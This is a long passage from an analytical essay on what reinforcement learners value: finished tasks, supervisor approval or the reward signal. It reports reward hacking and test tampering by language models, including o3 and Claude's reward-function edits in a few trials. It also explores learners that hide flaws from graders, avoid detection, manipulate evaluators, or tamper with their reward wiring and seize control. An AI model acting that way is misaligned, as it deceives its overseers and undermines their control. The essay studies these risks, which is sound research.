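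In the earlier arithmetic, where the learner could see the hand press the button, the finished task was worth only 0.225 after two rounds. With the hand out of sight, the task comes directly before the reward, and its value rises to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875. The final values matter more than the speed. When the press is visible, its value settles at 1 and the task's at 0.9, so a learner that could get the press without doing the work would do so. A learner that has never perceived a press would not want that shortcut.

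The optimist in the dialogue gives a matching example in which someone secretly connects a device to your brain's reward system and watches you through a one-way mirror. They press a button whenever you look at a wispy cloud, and you would end up liking wispy clouds. Unlike in the cookie machine example, there is no cookie to which your brain could attribute the reward.

The pessimist objects that you would end up liking to *look at* wispy clouds, just as people enjoy laying their head on a soft pillow but are indifferent to soft pillows they can't lay their head on. The optimist concedes this. (The pessimist also objects that a clever learner would know how its training works, but what happens when it finds out about the button is a separate question.) So hiding the press seems to keep value from attaching to the press, but the value may not attach to the task in the sense that a supervisor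 cares about.

### The clean floor, the tidying and the look of the room

Turner's robot might value trash being in the bin, its own act of putting it there, or the appearance of a tidy room. These values can lead to different behaviour. If a cleaner put the trash in the bin first, a robot that valued trash being there would already have what it wanted, while one that valued putting it there might tip the bin out and start again.

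The supervisor has some control over which of the two concepts gains more value. Suppose "the bin is full" and "I filled it" share credit by the rule used earlier for the decoy button, so that each active concept changes by half the prediction error. After the robot's first reward, both are worth 0.5. Then the cleaner fills the bin and the supervisor doesn't press the button. The robot expected 0.5 and got 0, so "the bin is full" drops to 0.25. On its next job the robot expects 0.75 and gets 1, which raises "the bin is full" to 0.375 and "I filled it" to 0.625. If this pattern continues, "the bin is full" loses a quarter of its value each round and "I filled it" gains the same amount. If the supervisor had also pressed the button for the cleaner's work, the two values after the robot's second job would have been reversed.

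A supervisor who wants a robot to care about floors should therefore press the button when the floor is clean, no matter who cleaned it. That feels unnatural because people tend to think of reward as something the robot gets for its own effort.

The room's appearance is harder to rule out. The supervisor presses when she believes the work is done, so she would also press for a convincing fake. Byrnes expects even the hidden press to fail for this reason. He thinks the learner would come to value seeming to complete the task, and would eventually want to get a copy of itself onto the internet to gather money and power.

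Turner (2022) developed the hopeful view at length in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*. He tells a story he considers plausible about how simple techniques, including a "+1 reward" button, could produce an AI that makes real diamonds rather than pursuing some odd proxy for them. The researcher John Wentworth complained that Turner had given no reason why the AI wouldn't learn to exploit flaws in how its trainers judged it.

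### Language models that cheat

By 2025 language models had become notorious for reward hacking, and people asked Turner whether he had been wrong. He replied in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025) that the phrase covers two behaviours. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to score well, for instance by writing the expected test answers into its code. In reward optimization, it pursues the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting its reward function. Turner had argued only against expecting reward optimization, and he thinks nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming. When Anthropic tried to gradually lead its model Claude into modifying its own reward function, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

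This is a fair defence of what the 2022 essay says about reward, but it gives little support to the idea that value goes to the task. In the trash room, specification gaming is like hiding trash under the rug, and overwriting the reward function is like shorting the wire. A model that hides the trash but doesn't short the wire still doesn't value clean floors. One commenter on Turner's defence observed that OpenAI's o3 seems to want to "solve the task", but that its idea of the task is closer to what earned reward than to what people meant, and can include tampering with the tests.

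The experiment by Højmark and colleagues is more direct evidence against this view. Whether their late version of o3 broke its promise in order to finish a coding job depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. If the model had valued finishing the job, that belief should have made little difference.

Turner used to argue that an AI early in training knows nothing about reward, so its first values must attach to something else, just as people come to love their friends long before they hear about dopamine. He has given up this argument because language models have read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement can strengthen thoughts about it. The same would be true of a brain-like learner if its supervisor followed Byrnes's advice and waited until it understood the world before pressing the button. Turner now thinks reward optimization is more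 likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously.

The number of different tasks may also matter. Turner noted in 2022 that if an AI has to solve mazes and also write sonnets, both tasks could strengthen thoughts about reward, while only the mazes would strengthen thoughts about mazes. *Physics of RL* (2026) gives a simple mathematical model of this. On each attempt at a task, the learner either reasons about what will earn reward or relies on skills specific to that task. Both approaches improve with practice, and either can eventually score perfectly. On a single task, reasoning about reward wins if it starts out more effective and the task-specific skills don't catch up too fast, or if it improves very quickly. With more tasks, reasoning about reward wins more easily, because what the learner picks up about reward on one task helps on the others.

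That result assumes that reasoning about reward gives some advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. No one has yet measured either in a brain-like learner. If both assumptions hold, a supervisor who wants her robot to care about trash should press the button only for trash and find another way to get the dishes done.

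## The view that value goes to the supervisor's approval

A supervisor who would press the button for a convincing fake also makes honest mistakes. She may not notice a wrapper that slid behind the bin, or she may miss a job the robot did properly in a corner the camera doesn't cover. In both cases, whether she presses depends on her opinion rather than the state of the floor. A learner that predicts its rewards carefully therefore has some reason to value her approval more than a clean floor.

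"Approval" can mean the supervisor's outward reaction, what she actually believes about the work, or the learner's prediction of how she would judge the work if she looked at it. Her reaction, a smile or a word of praise, appears on the video feed a second or two before her hand moves. The learner can only infer what she believes. Its prediction is part of its world model, so it can be active while the robot is still holding the wrapper, before she has turned her head.

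A learner that valued the smile would be satisfied if the supervisor smiled out of politeness. If it valued her verdict, she would have to believe the work was good, but she could be mistaken. If it valued a prediction that she would approve, it could be satisfied with work she never inspects, as long as she would have liked it.

The training setup determines which of these can get credit. When humans pause the learner to score its work, as in Byrnes's hidden press, they smile and reach their verdict while it isn't running, so only the forecast can be in the learner's mind when the reward arrives. When the press is visible, it comes later than the smile, the verdict and the forecast, and predicts the reward better than they do. The learner is therefore more likely to come to value approval when the press is hidden.

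### Graders make mistakes

Byrnes gives the main argument in his dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, after they have agreed to hide the button press. The pessimist expects a capable learner to form a concept like "how humans would evaluate this". The optimist agrees but thinks the learner would also value other concepts, such as following norms for their own sake, and that these could outweigh it. The pessimist replies that value will gradually move from the other concepts to the concept of human evaluation, by something like blocking, because only that concept predicts the reward correctly when the graders make a mistake.

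Suppose the robot does 100 jobs, finishing 95 and faking five. The supervisor overlooks five of the finished jobs and rewards all five fakes. "The trash is in the bin" then predicts her presses correctly 90 times out of 100, while a perfect forecast of her judgement would be right every time. A real forecast would be less accurate, because the learner has to guess what she will notice. Early in training, a robot that can see the bin clearly but knows little about her would predict its rewards better by attending to the bin. The pessimist's argument applies once the learner knows her well enough to anticipate her mistakes.

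The learner can come across those mistakes by accident. Byrnes imagines an AI that gets reward from watching films of happy people, because a trained model inside its reward function recognizes happiness. The AI starts making its own films, and while adjusting the settings it happens on an odd texture that the model scores absurdly high. At each step the AI aims for whatever it currently values most, but gets a slightly different result because the world is complicated. If that result earns more reward than usual, the AI aims for it next time. In the same way, a robot might accidentally drop a wrapper behind the bin, get its reward press a little sooner than usual, and be slightly more inclined to drop the next one there.

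In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes doubts that it would be enough for the supervisor to look under the rug and behind the bin. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what is visible from outside, as a button does. The learner can discover a rule only by sometimes breaking it, and no supervisor catches every violation. Her rewards are therefore consistent with "follow the rule unless she won't notice", but not always with "follow the rule". A robot caught using the rug learns that she checks under rugs. Byrnes also rejects the idea that the learner will settle on "follow the rule" because it is simpler. He points out that the game-playing program MuZero can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue.

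Byrnes compares the learner to a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and been harshly punished each time. If a riot left the guards dead and the front door open, the prisoner would still leave. The comparison supports Byrnes's argument less than it seems to, because the prisoner wanted freedom before the first attempt, for reasons the punishments didn't affect. The robot had no prior wish to hide trash and could only come to like it through button presses. If the supervisor caught every attempt from the beginning, hiding trash would never gain value, so the argument depends on some of the cheating succeeding.

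Byrnes originally put more weight on a further step, in which the learner slides gradually from flattery to manipulation to mind control. After criticism from readers, he gave this step less prominence and conceded that AI assistants helping with supervision might stop the learner from sliding far. He still expects such a learner to want to avoid detection rather than follow the rules.

How much value moves to the supervisor's approval should depend on how hard the work is to check. In a footnote, Byrnes says that if human graders reward an AI for scientific papers, he definitely expects it to want to impress them rather than to write a good paper. Even experts misjudge papers, so the AI would have many chances to learn the difference. It would have fewer chances with trash, because a supervisor who can walk around the room will seldom be wrong about it.

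### Her judgement today and her judgement after interference

The optimist also replies that "how humans would evaluate this" is ambiguous. It could mean the result of the evaluation procedure as it exists today, or whatever the procedure outputs in practice, including after the learner has tampered with it. The two concepts make identical predictions until the learner tampers, so the training data fit both equally well.

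A robot that values the supervisor's current judgement would behave very differently from one that values whatever judgement she ends up giving. If the robot could slip her a drug that made her delighted with any room, the first kind would see no point in it, because the room would still be a mess by her current standards. The second kind would have a strong reason to drug her. The pessimist assumed that a learner which values human evaluation will eventually force people to approve, and the optimist is right that this doesn't follow.

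However, the two concepts probably won't predict the reward equally well throughout a long training run. That would require a supervisor whom nobody can influence, and tampering comes in degrees. A robot that happens to finish its work when she is tired, or describes the job flatteringly before she looks, has already changed how she evaluates it. If that earns presses that her normal judgement would have withheld, then "whatever she ends up saying" has predicted the reward better than "what she would normally say".

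Even a robot that cares about the supervisor's current judgement, which is the more reassuring concept, still has a reason to put trash under the rug, because she currently judges a room with no visible trash to be clean.

### Caring about feedback without thinking about it

By this point in the dialogue, the optimist and the pessimist are considering three attitudes the learner might have toward human feedback. It might care explicitly, thinking about the evaluation and wanting it to be good. It might care implicitly, liking and disliking things that happen to line up with what graders notice. Or it might not care, or care so little that other motives determine what it does.

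The optimist first hoped for indifference, while the pessimist expected explicit concern. They eventually agree that indifference is implausible and that explicit concern is possible but avoidable. Implicit concern is the best they can hope for, and they think it is still very bad.

Byrnes's example of implicit concern is a learner that dislikes cheating in ways that others could see. It might never think about getting caught. A robot of this kind would dislike trash on top of the rug but not mind trash under it, much as a person might like one cheese and not another.

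The pessimist at first finds this hard to imagine, because people who break a norm without any inner objection usually do worry about getting caught. The optimist explains the difference by what comes before the punishment. A person sees somebody notice and scowl a fraction of a second before the bad feeling, and so attributes the feeling to the scowl, whereas a hidden button press comes with no such cue.

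Implicit concern may become explicit, though. Someone who enjoys twenty different dishes with cashews will eventually notice the pattern and start saying they love cashews. Similarly, Byrnes expects a clever learner to notice that the things it likes are the things nobody catches.

A change of supervisor would distinguish explicit concern from implicit concern. Suppose the robot learns that its new supervisor always looks under rugs. A robot with explicit concern would stop hiding trash there at once, whereas one with implicit concern would continue until it had missed a few rewards. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested behaved more like the robot with explicit concern, since what it had read about the grader changed its choices without any further rewards. This suggests that it was explicitly concerned with either the grader's verdict or the reward that depends on it.

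### Why people like approval

People want others to think well of them, which may seem to support the approval view. A baby gets milk and smiles from the same person, so perhaps smiles gain value from the milk. A supervisor's smile might gain value from the reward button in the same way.

Byrnes thinks human fondness for approval has a different origin. In a later post, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he proposes that the brain's reward function includes "Approval Reward", which is positive when you believe that a friend or someone you admire is thinking about you with pleasure, and negative when you believe they are displeased. Approval can be rewarding even if it has never come before food or anything else good. Byrnes describes the brain circuit behind this as putative, so the proposal is a hypothesis.

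If he is right, we can infer little about the button from the human case. Programmers who connect the reward function to a button on a wall have left out Approval Reward, so their learner values approval only to the extent that button presses have followed it.

The difference matters most for approval that exists only in the imagination. Byrnes notes that people can be motivated by how they would look to a cartoon character, or to Jesus. Someone who wants to live up to a cartoon character's standards has no reason to brainwash it, since it doesn't exist. This kind of pride resembles the forecast, and is a concern for approval that a supervisor might welcome. On Byrnes's account, it can last in people because imagining a friend's admiration brings a little reward. A button gives no reward for imagined approval, so a robot that imagined the supervisor admiring its work would lose interest in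 doing so, as it did in the unwired buttons.

The reward also doesn't depend on the learner's reasons. Byrnes's pessimist considers an AI that gets reward for saying what it believes. Sooner or later it will say something it only 95% believes and get the same reward, and then something it only 90% believes. The AI ends up valuing the statement, and the reward doesn't constrain whether it is sincere. Likewise, a robot that tidies because it wants to please the supervisor gets the same reward as one that tidies for any other reason, so the button presses don't specifically encourage a sincere wish to please.

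The remaining possibility is a desire for a result, that the supervisor be pleased. Byrnes considers what a powerful AI would do if it cared about nothing else. If it wanted people to be pleased with its answer in the short term, it would try to please and convince them rather than to be right. If it wanted them to be pleased in the long term, he thinks it would try to take over the world and brainwash them.

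He is exploring whether programmers should build something like Approval Reward into an AI, partly to add motives like pride that would push against this. He isn't sure it would work. He writes that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. An AI far more capable than the people around it might be able to think of lies that it had no realistic chance of being caught in, and then it would never picture getting caught.

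Byrnes's hypothesis could be wrong, and people may instead learn to like approval because it accompanies food and comfort. In that case, human experience would support the view that a supervisor's approval will gain value. Everyday observation can't show which explanation is right, because babies receive approval and care together from the start.

### Praise, petting and food

Dogs make better subjects because experimenters can separate praise from food. They are an imperfect stand-in for the learner, since people have bred them for human company and they may have some inborn liking for it. Gregory Berns, a neuroscientist who scans the brains of awake dogs, described two theories in the Christian Science Monitor article *Does your dog love you more than her dinner bowl?*. One is that dogs just want food and treat their owners as the means to get it. The other is that they value human contact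 in itself. According to the article, owners often give praise and food together, which makes it hard to know which one motivates the dog.

Feuerbacher and Wynne (2015), in *Shut up and pet me!*, compared praise with petting. Their first experiment used 42 dogs, according to Vetstreet's *Study Finds Dogs Prefer Petting to Praise*. Some were shelter dogs, some were pets tested with two strangers, and some were pets tested with their owner and a stranger. Maxwell (2015) describes the procedure in *Research Review*. The experimenters released each dog midway between two people sitting in chairs. For five minutes one person only praised the dog, saying things like "What a sweet dog you are!", while the other only petted it. They then swapped roles for another five minutes. All three groups spent more time near whoever was petting, even when the petter was a stranger and the owner was giving praise,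 and the dogs switched sides when the roles changed.

The second experiment had 72 dogs and only one person in the room, a stranger for the shelter dogs and the owner for the pets. Some dogs had three-minute sessions that alternated between petting and praise, some alternated between praise and no interaction, and some received petting every time. The dogs stayed close for petting and showed no sign of tiring of it over eight sessions. They stayed no closer for praise than when they were ignored. Feuerbacher and Wynne concluded that praise probably has to gain its value through specific conditioning, which means pairing it with something the dog already wants.

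A year later, Cook, Prichard and colleagues (2016), in *Awake canine fMRI predicts dogs' preference for praise vs food*, reported what looks like the opposite. They trained 15 dogs to lie still in a brain scanner and learn what each of three objects predicted. CPT, a dog-training company whose Mark Spivak co-wrote the study, describes the procedure. After the dog had looked at one toy for ten seconds, its hidden owner came into view and praised it. After another toy, a mechanical feeder gave it a piece of hot dog, and after a hairbrush nothing happened. Each dog saw each object 32 times. The researchers measured activity in the ventral caudate, a region that responds when an animal expects a reward. In 13 of the 15 dogs, the praise toy produced about as much activity as the food toy, or more. By CPT's count, four dogs strongly preferred praise, nine were about even and two strongly preferred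 food.

In a second round of scans, the owner failed to appear on a quarter of the praise trials. Dogs that had favoured the praise toy in the first round tended to show the strongest caudate response to the difference between getting and missing praise. The dogs also ran through a Y-shaped maze 20 times, with the owner at the end of one arm and a bowl of treats at the end of the other. The first scans predicted their choices well.

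In CPT, two dogs that had strongly preferred food in the scanner almost always ran to their owner in the maze. They were the most anxious of the group, so the researchers helped them get used to the place and tested them again, and this time they chose the food. Anxiety is a reasonable explanation, but the researchers retested only the dogs whose choices had contradicted their scans, which makes the agreement between scans and choices a little less impressive.

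The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because "praise" meant different things in them. Feuerbacher and Wynne's dogs heard a voice from someone who sat beside them throughout. Cook and colleagues' dogs saw their owner reappear, and in the maze the owner also petted them. Some of the response in the scans may have been pleasure at seeing the owner, and some of the maze choices may have been for the petting, which Feuerbacher and Wynne's dogs strongly liked. The alternatives also differed. Feuerbacher and Wynne compared praise with petting and silence, while Cook and colleagues compared it with food.

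A dog's choice between food and its owner also depends on how long it has gone without each. *Dogs and wolves differ in their response allocation to their owner/caregiver* discusses an earlier experiment in which most pet dogs preferred food to petting. Those dogs had gone at least an hour without food but no more than ten minutes without their owners. In Cook and colleagues' maze, according to CPT, the dogs with no strong preference tended to switch between owner and food as they got enough of each.

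The toys in Cook and colleagues' study are its most useful evidence about the button. A plastic toy presumably means little to a dog, but it came to excite a reward region because it reliably preceded something good. A supervisor's smile could gain value in the same way. The study is less informative about where praise itself gets its value. The abstract, reprinted in Discover's *Cutest MRI ever shows that most dogs prefer praise over food*, refers to the "intrinsic value of social praise", but these dogs were pets and may have heard praise alongside treats for years. But no food followed the praise on those 32 trials, so any value learned entirely from food should have started to fade. That favours an inborn liking for the owner's attention, though only slightly, because a dog might learn that different rules apply in the scanner.

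Feuerbacher and Wynne's pets had presumably also heard praise before meals and treats, yet they still valued it no more than silence. One possible reason is that owners talk to their dogs so much that it predicts very little. Wynne told Vetstreet that he spends half his day talking to his own dog. If a supervisor smiles only when she is about to press the button, her smile has the advantage that the toys had, but the robot has little reason to value a smile it sees all day.

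## The view that value goes to the reward signal itself

A smile that always comes just before the button press is appealing because of the press, and the press is appealing because of the reward. If both are appealing only because reward follows, it seems that a clever learner might stop caring about them and want the reward signal itself, however it arrives. In the trash room, the quickest way to get that signal is to open the wall and short the wire.

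The name for this, wireheading, comes from experiments in the 1950s in which a rat could press a lever to send current through a wire in its brain. James Olds reported that rats would press the lever for 24 hours without stopping to eat, drink or rest, until they collapsed. The experiments show how strongly direct stimulation can motivate an animal once it has felt it, but not that an animal would seek it out beforehand. The rats learned what the lever did by pressing it, and the lever was also a visible object that they touched just before every reward.

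Byrnes thinks a wireheading machine could be dangerous, even though it is easy to picture one as harmless, like someone in a drug haze. If it thought ahead, it would expect people to shut it down and repair the wire, so it would have a reason to seize control of its surroundings before wireheading.

### The box and the camera

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an idealized agent that learns about its goal from its observations. They argue that it can never separate a message from what the message is about. If people send it a large reward to show that something in the world pleases them, it may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

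Michael Cohen explains the idea with a magic box in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Because the box is always right, the builders can't have measured the wrong thing. But the agent can still form two hypotheses about whether its reward equals the number on the box or the number in the camera's image. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models. Both fit every past reward, because nothing has ever come between the box and the camera.

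*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article by Cohen and Hutter in The Conversation, describes an agent that can test whether its reward is the number on a box or the number its camera sees. The agent holds a piece of paper with a different number in front of the lens and gets a reward equal to the number on the paper. It then gives up the hypothesis about the box and tries to make the camera see a 1 forever. It can always use more energy to reduce the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a meddling human damages the camera, so it ends up competing with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

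In the trash room, the corresponding hypotheses are that reward comes when the supervisor presses the button and that reward comes when current flows in the wire. Shorting the wire would be equivalent to holding up the paper.

The interviewers asked whether builders could cover the camera a few times during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that they would need some signal for this, such as a second button. The agent could then adopt a slightly longer hypothesis, that reward is what the camera sees unless somebody has pressed the second button. He thinks enough such measures might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to consider, and he would like researchers to look into it.

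### The six assumptions

Cohen's conclusion depends on six assumptions, and he gives reasons why some of them might fail.

| Assumption | Step that needs it | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would | Thinking of the camera hypothesis at all | A program for a narrow task that never has to work out what it should be doing |
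| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Deciding that the question is worth settling | An agent that Cohen designed specifically to break this assumption |
| 3. It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the box hypothesis | Taking both hypotheses seriously | A chess program, for which "reward comes from winning" is by far the simpler idea |
| 4. Testing costs little | Carrying out the test | A short-sighted agent, for which a test uses up much of the time it cares about |
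| 5. Some course of action open to it would secure control of its reward | Acting on the result | An agent sealed in a room with its operator that cares only about rewards before the door opens |
| 6. An advanced agent beats a weaker one at any game it is possible to win | Overcoming the people who try to stop it | An agent no more capable than its supervisors |

An example shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions combine. Suppose the trash robot earns 1 unit of reward per job and gives the wire one chance in 1,000 of working. Testing the wire would mean giving up one job's reward. If it worked, the robot would get 10 units in the time a job takes, a gain of 9. The expected gain is 0.009 for each job still to come, so the test is worthwhile if the robot expects more than about 111 further jobs. If the robot gave the wire one chance in a billion, it would have to expect more than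 about 111 million.

The third assumption is easier to satisfy in the trash room than in chess. A chess program would need concepts of a planet, a computer and a process that judges the game before it could represent getting the reward without winning. A robot that works among wires and switches needs those concepts anyway, so it needs little more to form the extra hypothesis.

The calculation also assumes that the robot chooses actions by how much reward they will bring. A brain-like learner might accept everything Cohen says about where its reward comes from and still not act on it, because its value function may rate button presses highly and give no value to electrical current. Information about the source of reward is useful to such a learner only if it helps bring about things the learner already values, so a robot that values the supervisor pressing the button gains nothing by discovering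 that it could get reward without her.

The interviewers raised a version of this objection with Cohen, citing Turner's essay. Cohen asked them to imagine an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out from the score what counts as success in each game. It must therefore treat some observation as evidence about its goal, and it could tamper with that observation. Cohen also doubts that a machine could collect far more reward than any person without trying to. If someone says that a chess program just wants to win and doesn't want reward, Cohen would say that it believes reward comes from winning, and he regards the two descriptions as equivalent.

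For a brain-like learner, believing that reward comes from button presses is different from wanting button presses. If the learner only held the belief, a trustworthy electrician could change its behaviour by explaining the wire, but if it wants button presses, the explanation teaches it a new fact without giving it a new desire.

Cohen's video game example is harder to dismiss. A brain-like learner could pick up the goal of each game by updating its values after a few rewards, without ever thinking about reward. But after 100 games, the plan "find out what raises the score and do that" would have come before reward in every game, while any particular goal would have done so in only one, so the broader plan should gain a lot of value. However, that plan is about a score the learner sees on a screen, not the reward signal inside its own circuits.

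### A learner that has tried everything

Another argument for this view is that temporal-difference learning keeps changing a learner's values until nothing surprises the learner. Given unlimited time in a finite environment, the learner would try everything, including the wire, and its value function would come to predict future reward perfectly. The pessimist in Byrnes's dialogue says that such a learner would have a pure wireheading drive, wanting nothing except reward.

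The pressure towards valuing the reward signal itself exists from the beginning, even though nobody has unlimited time. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes compares this pressure to a river running towards the sea. Builders can plan to resist it, but he thinks they should expect the learning algorithm to find a way round that they hadn't thought of.

The pessimist adds that blocking would let a perfect predictor of reward take the value from every cue that was reliable but imperfect, as in the argument about graders' mistakes.

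The optimist replies that perfect prediction doesn't determine what the learner wants. Suppose the best way to get reward in some environment is to recharge batteries under certain conditions, and the fully trained learner does that. It might want reward and recharge batteries to get it, or it might just want to recharge batteries under those conditions. It would behave the same either way, and the pessimist concedes the point.

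The same gap appears in the trash room example. Suppose "she presses the button" and "reward is arriving" are always active together during training, and their values add up as they did for the decoy button. A value function predicts perfectly if it gives 1 to the press and 0 to the reward, 0 to the press and 1 to the reward, or 0.5 to each. These three functions differ only when the learner considers shorting the wire, which would deliver reward without a press. The first rates that plan at 0, the second at 1 and the third at 0.5.

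A learner that fully explored an environment containing the wire has already shorted it, and the optimist agrees that this learner would want to keep doing so. A learner that first encounters the wire after training might or might not short it, so the argument from full exploration gives little guidance about that case.

### The wire behind the wall

A commenter who discussed the problem with Byrnes thought that what a learner values would depend on its intelligence. A very simple learner would enjoy watching videos of the button going down, because they look the same as the real thing. A slightly smarter one would care about the actual button. An even smarter one would realize that a wire runs from the button to its own reward circuit. The commenter doubted that builders could stop the learner at just the right level of intelligence.

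Byrnes answered that the videos would lose their appeal through continued learning, as the unwired buttons did.

Byrnes gives a different answer about the wire. He assumes that the learner fully understands buttons, and imagines it keeping spare ones to wire up for its own projects. It may value presses of the real, wired button above everything else. Shorting the wire would then destroy what it values and also stop it from caring about the loss. He points out that valuing the button this way is a preference rather than a false belief, so getting smarter wouldn't correct it.

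Unlike the first answer, which relies on experience to correct the learner, the second works only if the learner never tries the wire, because the wire does bring reward. Byrnes accepts that experience pushes the learner closer to the reward signal at every level of the commenter's sequence. He calls wireheading an attractor, because trying it once would update the learner's value function and make the learner want to do it again. He and the commenter therefore agree that wireheading would take hold if the learner tried it, but they disagree about whether a learner that merely knew about the wire would try it.

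The commenter argued that people mostly don't wirehead because evolution did a great deal of learning before we were born and left us caring about the real world in a particular way. On this account, a plan that relied only on what an agent learns for itself would always have wireheading as an attractor, so builders should do some of the learning outside the agent. Byrnes doesn't claim to have a safe plan, but he guesses that one exists.

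*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes how reasoning alone might lead a learner to tamper with its reward mechanism. An AI that had no chance to do this during training might later think about the possibility and reinterpret its past rewards as having come from that mechanism. The paper compares this with a trained bear, for which the reward mechanism is the person handing over a fish. On Byrnes's account, the reinterpretation would change the learner's beliefs but not its desires. The bear comparison doesn't show which account is right, because a bear that snatched the fish would be taking something it could see and smell, not stimulating its own brain.

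*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that people can easily see how tampering would raise an agent's reward, so an advanced system designed to maximize reward could presumably see it too. This is a convincing argument that the system could recognize the opportunity. A brain-like learner would also recognize it, but its planner doesn't maximize reward.

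Training the value function on imagined experiences could remove this protection. Cohen observes that evolution could adapt people to sperm banks only after real sperm banks existed, whereas a program with a world model can generate imagined experiences and train on them. If the world model correctly predicted that a shorted wire would produce reward, the wire would gain value without the learner ever touching it. Byrnes's reply works only if desires change in response to actual rewards but not imagined ones.

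### The massage chair

The pessimist in Byrnes's dialogue tries to show that people would readily wirehead if nothing else were at stake. Suppose a button could produce the same good feeling in your body as a massage chair by acting directly on your brain, with the same price, health effects and risk of addiction. The pessimist says that you wouldn't care which one you got, which suggests that you only ever wanted the reward, not the chair.

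The optimist objects that this button supplies more than reward. A massage lasts for some time and produces a distinct bodily feeling. Like the cookie, that feeling probably gets most of the credit, and the pessimist's button reproduces it. If people wanted reward alone, the example would work just as well with a button that produced reward and no sensation. It is much less obvious that anyone would want to press that button, and the pessimist concedes the point.

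In the trash room, the sight of the supervisor's hand pushing the button plays the same role as the feeling of the massage. A learner that valued this sight might at first be tempted by a perfect recording of it, even though the recording would bring no reward. It might also have no interest in the wire, which would bring reward without the sight. But the recording would lose its appeal after a few viewings, and the learner would start to find the wire appealing after using it once.

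Byrnes thinks almost everyone has a weak wireheading drive, meaning that they want to feel good but also care about other things. He finds it hard to see how builders could keep a brain-like learner from developing one too. One reader suggested keeping the reward signal out of the world model's inputs, so that the learner would have no variable for it and couldn't want it. The reader noted that this would work only until the learner inspected its own running program.

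### Judging the future by present values

An ordinary reward maximizer predicts what its reward function will output in each possible future, including futures in which it has altered the function or its wiring. Researchers have also studied agents designed to resist tampering, which predict what will happen and score those events with the utility function they have now. Suppose that in one future the floor is clean and an intact wire sends a reward of 1, and in another the floor is dirty and a shorted wire sends 10. The reward maximizer scores these futures at 1 and 10, while an agent whose present utility function counts clean floors scores them at 1 and 0.

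Byrnes says that a brain-like learner is close to the second kind, but every real reward edits its utility function. It therefore has the same reason to avoid the wire as Turner's AI has to avoid pressing the button, if it understands its own situation and can act with foresight. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* also allows that a learner might want to prevent a change in its desires but be unable to. The pessimist in the dialogue similarly says that much of the learning happens early, before the learner is capable of foresight.

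Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built agents that use their current values to decide what to learn from. When an agent receives a reward that differs enough from its prediction, it trains two temporary copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without it. It runs both copies forward and scores the results with its current estimates of reward and value. If the copy trained on the new experience scores lower, the agent discards that experience.

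They tested the method in four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks. In one gridworld, diamonds earn a point and rocks lose one, but a switch changes the reward for rocks to +10. In another task, a robot arm can collect a bonus of 50 by staying in a small region for 15 frames, which triggers a hidden button. Ordinary learners came to exploit these false rewards and did worse at the real task as a result. The screened learners did about as well at the real task as learners trained on the true reward.

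This qualifies what Byrnes and the commenter agreed on. The screened agents received false rewards but weren't hooked, because they threw out the experience before it could change their values. Trying the short-circuit hooks a learner only if it can't refuse to learn from the experience. People can't refuse, but a program that controlled its own training might be able to.

In one variation, Opryshko and colleagues had the agent compare itself before and after a single small update, and screening no longer reliably prevented the exploits. By the time the agent's behaviour changed, its value estimates already favoured the new behaviour. A learner that checked each small shift in its desires as it happened could drift towards the wire in the same way. To avoid this, it would need to forecast where the shifts were leading.

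The agents also needed suitable values to start with, so screening made no difference without some initial training in which the exploit was absent. In a box-pushing task, 100 steps of this training were enough in some runs, and 300 were enough in all of them.

In one gridworld, which resembles Cohen's problem with the camera, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but a bucket makes every tomato look watered. Screening worked only when the researchers gave the agent a model that tracked the true state of the tomatoes. An agent that could predict only what it would see had no way to prefer watered tomatoes to tomatoes that only looked watered.

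The researchers added the screening themselves, so the experiments don't show that a brain-like learner would develop it. In most of the tests, the agent also made its forecasts using the true rules of the simulation. The researchers tried a learned world model only in the box-pushing task, where it worked. Forecasts from a learned model may be less reliable in a richer world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that when an agent can choose from a large range of policies, an imperfect model will almost inevitably rank some pair of them in the wrong order. A learner could therefore misjudge how shorting the wire would affect it. However, the paper also derives a planning horizon within which the agent can avoid a less strict version of the problem.

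An agent can interfere with a camera without valuing the reward signal. *MONA* (2025) describes a gridworld in which an agent gets a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push in all of them. An agent that wanted boxes in the hole would do this even if it had no interest in the signal.

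Even a learner that would never choose to short the wire might do it by accident. If the chance were one in 10,000 each day, the chance over ten years would be about 31%. With the step size used earlier, a single unexpected reward of 1 would raise the value of whatever the learner was thinking about from 0 to 0.5. A learner that could screen its experiences might reject this one, but it would judge the experience by its existing values. Opryshko and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle around collecting boosts instead of finishing the course. If an agent's estimates already favour the boosts, screening won't remove that preference. Likewise, a robot that already valued button presses could reject the experience of shorting the wire and still value the presses.

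## How timing decides what gets credit

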